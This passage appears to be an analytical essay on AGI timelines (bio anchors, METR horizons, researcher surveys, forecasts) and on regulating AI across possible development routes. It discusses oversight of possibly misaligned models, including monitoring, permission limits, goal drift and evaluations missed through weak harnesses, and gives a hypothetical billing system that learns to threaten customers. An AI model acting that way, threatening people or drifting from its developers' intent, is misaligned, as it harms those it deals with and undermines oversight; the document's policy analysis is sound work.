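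Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective, reviews other critics' objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expected a new kind of method to make the whole calculation irrelevant before the 2050s, because so many people would be looking for one. No such method has replaced deep learning, though his expectation of an earlier date looks better than Cotra's forecast. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values, instead of ranges, for quantities such as algorithmic progress.

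Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn were right about algorithmic progress. Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower and assumed a halving every two to three years, though she said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Epoch's later data suggested that efficiency tripled every year.

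According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch's figures imply 10.7-fold. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model added the effect of AI on AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

Faster compute growth also makes the choice of anchor matter less. In the table, the short-horizon and evolution hypotheses are 16 years apart at the slower rate and about nine at the faster one. The last row still has no date, however quickly compute grows. A forecast can therefore become more precise about the known routes without reducing the uncertainty about an unknown one.

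Cotra had already moved her own dates for a different reason. In Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she raised her probability by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. The change she considered most important was that she now thought a model would need to do less. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, but by 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since faster research would soon supply the rest.

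She had seen little evidence that efficient learning of new skills had become easier to train, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. So part of the ten-year shift came from her changed view of what the target required.

### Missing abilities in a trend

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, traces the compute-based method back to Hans Moravec in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Moravec compared computers with the brain's processing speed. In 1988 he predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. The group's own model instead extrapolates METR's time horizon until AI can take over the coding in AI research, then estimates how much faster the rest of the research would go.

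METR's horizon measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's measures how much experience a learner needs before it can tell what works. Astral Codex Ten treats them as nearly the same and concludes that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor. That doesn't follow, because a model may learn to do long tasks by training on many short ones.

If models lacked something that months of work require, the AI Futures model could represent the gap as a longer horizon for them to reach. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's guess that serious self-improvement would begin at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months. If the horizon were 16 hours and doubled every four months, it would reach a working month of 160 hours after about 13 months and a working year of 2,000 hours after about 28. Raising the requirement from a working month to a working year would therefore delay the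 result by only about 15 months.

The shape of the trend matters more. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland of AI Futures discusses when time horizons would become infinite. A system that noticed and fixed its mistakes better than people do could outperform them at tasks of any length, so its horizon would have no limit. The trend can reach that point only if each doubling of the horizon eventually takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less, infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total.

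Someone who thinks AI systems lack lasting learning might expect each doubling of the time horizon to take longer than the last, because longer tasks depend more on such learning. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to one of a working year takes about seven doublings. At four months each, they would take 28 months. If the first took four months and each later one were 10% shorter than the last, they would take 21 months, or 38 months if each were 10% longer. METR can't yet reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its data can't be used to tell which of these patterns is right.

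Cotra's framework reserves some probability for the possibility that none of its hypotheses is correct. A trend line includes no such allowance unless the forecaster adds one by judgement. Extrapolating the trend assumes that a missing ability will arrive on schedule, as earlier ones did. That may be true, but the trend is measured on tasks that can be completed without the ability. The target also changes along the way. According to Sarma and colleagues, the group's standard for a fully general system includes adapting to new situations and learning new skills, which automated coding might not require.

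### A worked mixture

A forecaster can keep the routes separate by giving each a weight and a chance of success by some date. Every number in this example is invented.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of AGI by 2032 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale is enough | 0.40 | 80% | 32% |
| Scale needs continuous feedback as well | 0.35 | 45% | 15.75% |
| Something unknown is missing | 0.25 | 15% | 3.75% |
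| **Total** | **1.00** | | **51.5%** |

Suppose the forecaster reads a good argument that people learn in a way nobody understands, and moves a weight of 0.10 from the first hypothesis to the last. The total falls to 45%, so the median date moves from before the end of 2032 to after it, even though the forecaster hasn't changed any estimate of how fast each route would go. The total also depends on the 15% in the third row, which seems hard to justify. Raising it to 35% with the original weights would add 5 points to the total.

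A single probability doesn't show these differences. Another person might be certain that feedback is necessary and give feedback a 51.5% chance of working by 2032. The two people would give the same total probability but react very differently if a frozen model did every job well.

Forecasters should also change the weights if AGI fails to arrive, not just add a few years to the predicted date each time it passes. Without AGI by the end of 2032, the weight on scale would fall from 0.40 to about 0.16 and the weight on something unknown would rise from 0.25 to about 0.44. The weights on Cotra's anchors would shift too. If we treat each anchor's median as a sharp threshold, and effective compute passes all of them except evolution without producing transformative AI, the share for "none of these" rises from 10% to 50%.

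### What researchers think about the route

Surveys are one possible source of weights. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by its panel on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

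This does not mean that scale has a 24% chance. If the 76% of respondents gave scale a 40% chance on average and the rest gave it 70%, the average across all respondents would be 47%. The respondents were also judging the approaches of the time, before most of the progress described earlier on unfamiliar puzzles and long tasks.

Secondary accounts have changed the claim as well. *Beyond big models*, which Brodsky wrote for IBM, describes the result as a belief that deep learning alone isn't enough. A researcher who expected a better kind of deep learning to succeed could reject that belief and still think scaling current approaches would fail. Francesca Rossi, a past president of the AAAI, told Brodsky that she favours combining neural networks with explicit reasoning. The 76% figure doesn't show how many respondents agree with her about what is missing.

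In autumn 2023, a larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues. It asked some of them how past progress would have differed if the previous decade had seen only half as much of each of five inputs. They thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computation would have slowed progress most, and that less algorithmic progress or research effort would have slowed it least. But they considered all five inputs important, so their answers don't support the view that cheaper computation produced nearly all the progress.

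### Every task and every occupation

The 2023 survey was mainly designed to collect forecast dates, which show how much the wording of a target can matter. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", which exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption".

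The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116, which is a very odd gap. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation. Full automation should then be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by any given date. Yet the surveys of 2016 and 2022 also put full automation later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), which reported the 2016 results, put it 122 years away.

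Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. The question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations didn't. Before answering the occupations question, respondents also estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and named an occupation that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties. They may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

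Others have repeated the last of these misreadings. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation in the survey requires economic deployment, although the survey's definition excludes it. In one place they also define high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most professions as well as a typical person. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is a much easier standard to meet. A reader who relied on it might think the 2047 date was for that level of ability, when respondents had considered a machine that outperforms everyone at every task.

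The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the first form gave a median of 17 years and the second gave 34. The published date of 2047 weights the two equally, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

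The survey's method of combining answers also handles uncertainty about the route to AGI poorly. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with a single peak, to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. Someone who expects AGI within ten years if scale is enough, and in the next century if it isn't, would have a distribution with two peaks, which the fitted curve merges into one. The fitted probability of AGI also approaches 100% over time, so it can't represent a belief that a missing ingredient may never be found.

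### Newer forecasts

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids some of these problems by defining its targets with concrete tests. In July 2026 its forecasters' median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker target includes a conversation test, school-level mathematics and a video game that the system must explore within 100 hours of play. The stronger one requires a longer, harder conversation test, programming skill, broad knowledge and the ability to assemble a model car from instructions.

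A system could pass all of these tests without remembering anything from one month to the next. Sarma and colleagues make the more general point that a question can be settled only if its target is narrow, and narrow targets are easier to reach. They report that in 2020 the community expected AGI in about 2070, and in early 2026 it expected AGI in about 2033. The change is still informative, but the forecast is for when a system will pass the tests, not when one will take over the clerk's job.

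The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a much stricter target for its panel, which answered in April and May. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

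The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

News reports can easily drop the condition. Multiplying the figures for the two parts gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put an even chance in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the typical answers to the two parts may come from different experts. The panel was also forecasting when it would agree that the system exists, which might be some years after the system is built.

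| Forecast | What must happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes harder tests, including assembly | October 2032 |
| Grace and colleagues, every task | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
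| Grace and colleagues, every occupation | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Asking people to predict a panel's opinion can cause confusion. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post announcing the panel, a reader criticised an earlier question that asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios, slow, moderate and rapid progress, as the best description of 2030. Someone sure that 30% would choose rapid progress should answer 30%, even if she thought rapid progress almost impossible, so the reader doubted that the answers were probabilities of the scenarios. The institute agreed to correct a related error in how it had described the answers.

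The panel's short-term forecasts are easier to check, and progress has often been faster than its members expected. When the 2026 survey opened, the longest software task that a model could complete with 80% reliability took a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

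These errors are a reason to move long-term dates earlier, but it's unclear by how much, because developers can train directly for benchmarks, while the panel's definition of AGI includes many jobs where success is harder to check. Sarma and colleagues also mention an old pattern in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The respondents who gave 2047 and the institute's experts who gave 2050 were both forecasting 24 years ahead. But in 2022 researchers put high-level machine intelligence 38 years away, so the pattern doesn't always hold.

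## Planning for risk without knowing the route

Planners who had a reliable date for AGI would still not know what to watch or whom to regulate. If larger models are enough, the main actors will be a few companies with enormous data centres. If general systems have to learn while in use, the dangerous changes may happen after release, in thousands of separate offices. If AGI requires a new algorithm, the people who discover it may not need a large data centre.

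### If scale is enough

Very large training runs are hard to hide. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, cite an Epoch AI study of whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, would be feasible by 2030 on data-centre campuses that draw 1 to 5 gigawatts. That is about the output of one to five large nuclear reactors, so outsiders would see the building sites, power contracts and chip orders years in advance. Few organisations could pay for such a run, and a regulator could identify all of them.

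However, outsiders can't tell by looking at a data centre whether it is being used to train a huge model or to answer customers' questions. Abilities can also appear at a scale nobody predicted, even when the spending was public.

The most advanced models may remain limited to a few developers while less advanced ones spread widely. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and his colleagues estimated, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in a little over two years, and cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. Anyone who steals a finished model's weights avoids the cost of training altogether. Heavy spending therefore gives some warning of the first dangerous systems, but much less warning of how many people will have one two years later. A small number of developers is easier to supervise, but each then holds a great deal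 of power, which is a risk in itself.

### If systems learn in use

While a model's weights stay fixed, every copy is the same, so a test of one applies to all of them. If the weights change as the system works, the results of a test before release apply only to the system as it was when tested.

Suppose two firms use copies of a billing system that learns from how quickly customers pay. One copy learns that customers pay sooner when it threatens to report them to a credit agency. The other becomes very polite because threats drive customers away. Nobody taught either copy to behave this way, and the developer tested neither in its present state.

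Checking a sample of copies may not reveal the problem. If 10,000 copies learned separately, each with a 0.1% chance a month of picking up a dangerous habit, about 119 would have one after a year. Inspectors who tested 100 copies at random would still have a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong. Large numbers of different copies are practical because, as Transformer notes, the extra weights from low-rank adaptation take up only about as much memory as a short iPhone video.

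The developer could instead pool the lessons and send everyone the same update. The copies would stay alike, and the developer could test each update first. But a bad lesson that passed the test would reach every customer at once. Pooling would also favour the developer with the most customers. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes "development flywheels", in which use of a system generates data for it to learn from, and reports simulations in which such feedback widens a leader's advantage without recursive self-improvement.

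One objection is that models with fixed weights already change their behaviour through context and stored notes. For example, the billing system could write itself a note that threats work. The objection is correct, so the problem can arise even when the weights stay fixed, though a note is easier to find and delete than a change to the weights.

Developers could also save earlier versions of a system and return to one when something goes wrong, though they would lose everything useful it had learned since. A system that learns in use might correct a dangerous mistake the same day, while a frozen one would repeat it until the next release. Employers already manage staff who change over time by supervising them and limiting what they can do alone. This works partly because employees change slowly and don't all learn the same bad habit overnight.

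### If an algorithm is missing

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* opens with a scenario it associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little compute. The system doesn't care whether people live or die, because nobody has found a way to make it care. All this could happen without any visible build-up.

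A rough calculation shows why people take this seriously. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, though his range was very wide. At that rate, a brain does about 6 × 10^23 operations by the age of 20. A thousand chips that each do 10^15 useful operations a second would do as many in about a week, and renting them at $3 an hour each would cost roughly $500,000.

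But Cotra's median for the human-lifetime hypothesis was 10^28 FLOP, partly because she expected the first machines to learn less efficiently than a brain. By the same calculation, that much computation would cost about $8 billion. The danger from a small group therefore depends heavily on how efficient the first version of the algorithm is.

If a new algorithm for general intelligence were efficient, the chips to run it on a huge scale would already exist, since companies have bought them for language models. Anyone who knew the algorithm could quickly go from one working system to a great many. It would also be harder to keep secret than a large model's weights, because it might fit on a few pages or in a researcher's memory, while a trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte.

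There are several reasons to doubt that the change would be so sudden. Neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its learning algorithm. The success of language models, which is the main reason many people expect AGI soon, doesn't give us grounds to expect a completely different method in the next ten years. The missing piece might also be an addition to language models, in which case the companies that own the best ones would have a large advantage. New methods often start out worse than old ones, which would give other people time to notice. AI systems that do research could shorten the search, but the best of these currently belong to large companies, so the discovery might still come from one of them.

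### Google DeepMind's assumptions

Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI, and list five assumptions behind it. They assume that:

- developers will keep using the current paradigm for the foreseeable future;
- AI abilities will not stop at the human level;
- the timing of powerful AI is uncertain, but it could plausibly arrive by 2030;
- AI that does research could speed up its own development;
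- general abilities will not jump suddenly while compute, data and research effort grow gradually.

The plan covers systems that perform at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It deals mainly with people who misuse a system and systems that knowingly act against their developer's intentions. To prevent misuse, the developer tests models for dangerous abilities and restricts access to those that have them. To prevent a model from acting against its intentions, the developer trains it with human judgements made with AI help, then monitors it and limits its permissions in case the training has failed.

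Because AGI might come soon, Shah and colleagues prefer measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer more general theoretical guarantees, but doubt these would be ready in time. The choice is reasonable, but it makes the plan more vulnerable to a change in training methods.

In the paper, "the current paradigm" means scaling up compute and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. In *45*, an AXRP podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked Samuel Albanie, who worked on this part of the paper, what would fall outside the paradigm. Albanie said that an approach without transformers would still fall within it, as would even evolutionary search. Copying human brains into computers would fall outside it, as would systems of logical rules that did little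 learning. Filan observed that a more specific assumption about the paradigm would be harder to believe but would justify more research.

This loose definition matters because it would also cover many rivals to today's language models. Sutton's OaK clearly fits, since it learns and plans. An efficient brain-like algorithm is a borderline case, because it would learn but might not need much scale. The paradigm, as Shah and colleagues define it, could therefore continue even if the fixed weights and giant training runs that many safety measures rely on disappeared.

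They defend the assumption by arguing that current methods have a strong record, that compute, data and efficiency can probably keep growing until 2030, and that no mature alternative is close. They add that money and expertise have gathered around current methods, which discourages people from trying others. But they acknowledge that the rising cost of training makes a cheaper alternative more attractive. A commentary, *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, finds their defence "strong and convincing" but says they should be more uncertain.

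Filan suggested a crude way to express that uncertainty, Laplace's rule of succession. If a paradigm has lasted n years and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it lasts another m years is:

P = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If we date the paradigm from about 12 years before the interview, it had a 72% chance of lasting five more years and a 39% chance of lasting 20. If we date it from seven years before, the five-year figure falls to 62%. The rule doesn't use anything we know about AI, so these numbers are only a starting point. Still, based on them, planning for a single paradigm seems reasonable for a few years but not for a generation. Albanie thought it highly likely that Google DeepMind would revise the plan within that time.

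Shah and colleagues consider two ways the assumption could be wrong. If progress stalls before AI becomes capable of severe harm, much of their research will lose its relevance, but so will the danger it addresses. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they will have to fundamentally rethink their approach. It may already be too late for a stall to remove all the danger. If OpenAI is right to rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a stall now would leave at least one dangerous ability in place.

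### What the plan leaves for later

Recent results also bear on some of the plan's narrower assumptions. Shah and colleagues discuss "goal drift", in which a model learns so much from its context that its concepts and aims change after training, "potentially invalidating any training-based safety". In April 2025 they postponed work on this problem because models seemed poor at such learning, citing the ARC puzzles as easy for people and hard for AI. Models with fixed weights have since mastered ARC-AGI-3's games. This does not show that goal drift has begun, because learning a game's rules is very different from acquiring new goals. But it greatly weakens one reason for postponing the work, and Shah and colleagues recommended monitoring how well models learn from context.

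They also did not expect AI systems to edit their own weights in the foreseeable future, and deferred those risks. Experiments in which a small model writes its own training material come close to this. The experiments are far from a commercial product, but if developers succeed in building systems that keep learning while in use, the deferred problems will become central.

The measures against misuse assume that dangerous abilities arise in models from a few large developers. Shah and colleagues warn that this assumption could fail if the danger came from combining parts that are each easy to reproduce. Removing an ability from one part would then achieve little, because someone could rebuild that part without the safeguard. An efficient new algorithm would cause a similar problem.

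Shah and colleagues' assumption about sudden jumps concerns inputs rather than time. They can tolerate surprises that are fairly small, rare and confined to one ability, since developers can then test each model and fix what they find before building a much stronger one. Suppose a company tests whenever its effective compute has grown fourfold. If that takes a year, its researchers have a year to fix any problems. If AI-run research cuts that to three months, the step between models is no bigger, but the researchers have a quarter of the time. Shah and colleagues would use AI to speed up safety research as well, but they admit that nobody can predict whether AI will help safety research as much as it helps the AI development that safety research has to keep up with.

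Monitoring and limited permissions are the safety measures that would keep working best if the AI paradigm changed. Shah and colleagues treat a possibly misaligned model like an untrusted employee with restricted access to files and equipment. A company can monitor and restrict a system without knowing how it learned, but it has to understand roughly what the system is doing, which becomes harder as the system becomes more capable than its overseers.

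### Rules that count computation

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold on other grounds, such as how many businesses use them.

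American rules have set the threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor rescinded, required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses 10^26 FLOP, and counts compute that a developer adds later through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Keep the Future Human, which argues for strict limits on AI, proposes that American companies register every training run above 10^25 FLOP.

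The great advantage of a compute threshold over a test of abilities is that a developer can tell before training starts whether a model will cross it. But Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds crude. The same amount of compute can produce very different abilities, developers may design their models to stay just below the threshold, and outsiders often can't check the compute figures.

A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold of 10^25 once separated the leaders from nearly everyone else. With 10,000 of the chips assumed above, a developer could now reach it in 12 days for about $8 million. As computation gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed the threshold, while better algorithms let developers keep some dangerous ones below it. Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models, but also more of the dangerous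 ones.

When models keep learning in use, it is harder to decide which compute to count. Suppose a model takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and 10,000 copies then each use another 10^22 FLOP learning from different customers. Each copy's total stays below 10^26, although together the copies have used that much for learning alone. European Commission guidelines published in 2025 say that a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A copy that learned a job for years might never reach a third, even if its behaviour had changed a great deal.

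An algorithm as efficient as the brain would fall below these thresholds. Carlsmith's estimate implies that a human's learning up to age 20 takes about one-sixteenth of the compute set by the European threshold and 1/160 of that set by the Californian one. Thresholds low enough to catch such an algorithm would also cover a vast number of harmless models. Compute thresholds therefore work best as an easy way to decide which developers to examine first, although a model below them may still be dangerous.

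### Rules that test abilities

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written frameworks that require stronger safeguards when a model gains a particular dangerous ability. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, a model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it could do things like find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A company can apply such a framework without deciding whether its model is an AGI.

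Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to such abilities as soon as they exist, even if nobody has released the model. A system that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is already a concern inside the laboratory that built it. Outside evaluators would therefore need access before release and enough expertise to use it. They would also need to judge whether an ability would matter in practice, since an attacker may face obstacles that a test leaves out.

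Showing that a model lacks an ability is difficult because the result can depend heavily on the harness, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 did. If evaluators use a weak harness in a safety test, they could conclude that a model is harmless just before a customer finds a better way to run it. They should try hard to get the model's best performance, and repeat the test when harnesses improve.

Shah and colleagues write that a developer can argue a system is safe either because it is unable to cause severe harm or because attackers in a realistic trial could not get past its safeguards. If the system learns in use, either argument can go out of date without a new release, because the system may gain the missing ability or lose the habits that made it refuse. The developer would need to say how long a test result remains valid, or how much the system may change before someone must test it again.

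Capability thresholds suit every route better than compute thresholds do, because they are based on what a system can do. But a small group with a new algorithm may have no framework for applying them, and outsiders unaware of its system wouldn't ask for a test. Companies also write and interpret their own frameworks, and their income depends partly on the result.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

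Lawmakers have already considered AI that changes after approval, though mostly in products with a narrow purpose. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". It sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems that keep learning, such as some used to choose job applicants or assess loan applications. Their developers must guard against feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs.

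A substantial change to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment. The Act exempts changes caused by continued learning if the developer specified them in advance and included them in the original assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar procedure for medical devices, called the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

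For example, the plan for software that checks brain scans for signs of a stroke might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test cases and doesn't raise more false alarms than before. If an update failed these tests, the old version would stay in use. Using the software to look for tumours would go beyond the plan and require a new application.

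This works because the software has one purpose and its makers can measure success. The manufacturer of a general system can't list what it will learn, because it is meant to learn things nobody foresaw. The clerk's employer, for example, could not have predicted in January that by June she would be able to recognise an awkward customer from an old letter.

A plan for a general system might have to limit what the system may do instead of what it may learn. A firm could let its billing system learn anything about customers, but forbid it to change bank details, threaten anyone or issue a refund above €500 without approval. Ordinary software outside the model could enforce the limits on refunds and bank details. Threats can be subtle, which makes them harder for that software to recognise, so the firm would also need to read a sample of the system's letters.

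### The cost of preparing for the wrong future

The people responsible for these rules may not agree on what they are preparing for. Sarma and colleagues report that in exercises in 2024, participants' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected. Someone who thinks of AGI as cheap labour will worry about unemployment, while someone who thinks of it as a machine that improves itself will worry about losing control.

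A common argument for preparing early is that being unprepared would cost far more than preparing for something that never happens. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously but think it can justify almost any precaution. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and each precaution costs $1 billion and halves the remaining risk. The first precaution is worth $5 billion, the second $2.5 billion and the third $1.25 billion, so it makes sense to pay for three. But if the chance is only 0.1%, even the first is worth just $500 million, less than it costs. Nobody can estimate the chance accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

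The harms of too much precaution are also easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that only large companies can afford to follow, limits on open models that leave power with a few laboratories, and restrictions on AI tools that people need for defence. Rules may also discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted. A rule designed for the wrong route could cause these harms without any benefit. For example, strict limits on large training runs would slow the biggest companies but might do nothing about an efficient new algorithm, and could even encourage people to look for one.

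They would give priority to measures that would be useful whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different method. They recommend government experts who understand AI, independent organisations that can test it, systems for tracking its abilities, and international forums. They would tie other policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should follow demonstrated abilities, support for research should continue throughout, and help for workers can respond to actual job losses. But governments would have to start setting up benefit systems and training programmes years earlier, because these take so long to create.

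Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep as many options open as it can. Their strategy aims neither to win a race to AGI nor to slow AGI down. But choosing not to slow AI down is also a bet. If scale is enough, a few governments could probably restrict the largest training runs now, but they may lose that option as computation gets cheaper. If the missing ingredient is an efficient algorithm, they may never have had it.

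Measures that are useful on every route may not be sufficient on any of them. A well-equipped testing institute could examine a large company's next model and re-examine a system that learns in use, but it could do little about a discovery it had not heard of. Sarma and colleagues also concede that many of these preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. That is a reason to begin with measures that take effect quickly, such as access for outside testers, before those that take a decade.

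They recommend deciding in advance which events should make planners think again, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. But they warn against treating such events as automatic triggers. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. As a compromise, a government could commit in advance to a public review by a fixed date and leave its response open. It could still ignore the review, but it would have to do so publicly.

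The table rates how well each measure would work on each route. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested most of these measures against a system as capable as the ones they are meant for.

| Measure | If scale is enough | If systems learn in use | If an algorithm is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Identify the leading developers, but need regular revision | Cover the original training but may miss later learning | Probably miss an efficient algorithm |
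| Tests of dangerous abilities before release | Useful if the harness is good enough | Useful until the system changes | Useful only if testers know whom to test |
| Repeated tests, with earlier versions saved | Useful as harnesses improve | Essential | Useful, but may be too slow |
| Monitoring and limits on what a system may do | Useful | Useful whatever each copy has learned | Useful if the discoverers adopt them |
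| Protection of weights against theft | Very useful, because weights are expensive to reproduce | Useful, but there are more copies to guard | Little help if the algorithm leaks |
| Government experts who follow AI research | Useful | Useful | Perhaps the best chance of a warning |
| Help for displaced workers, set up in advance | Useful | Useful, especially if copies pool what they learn | Useful, but job losses may come too quickly |
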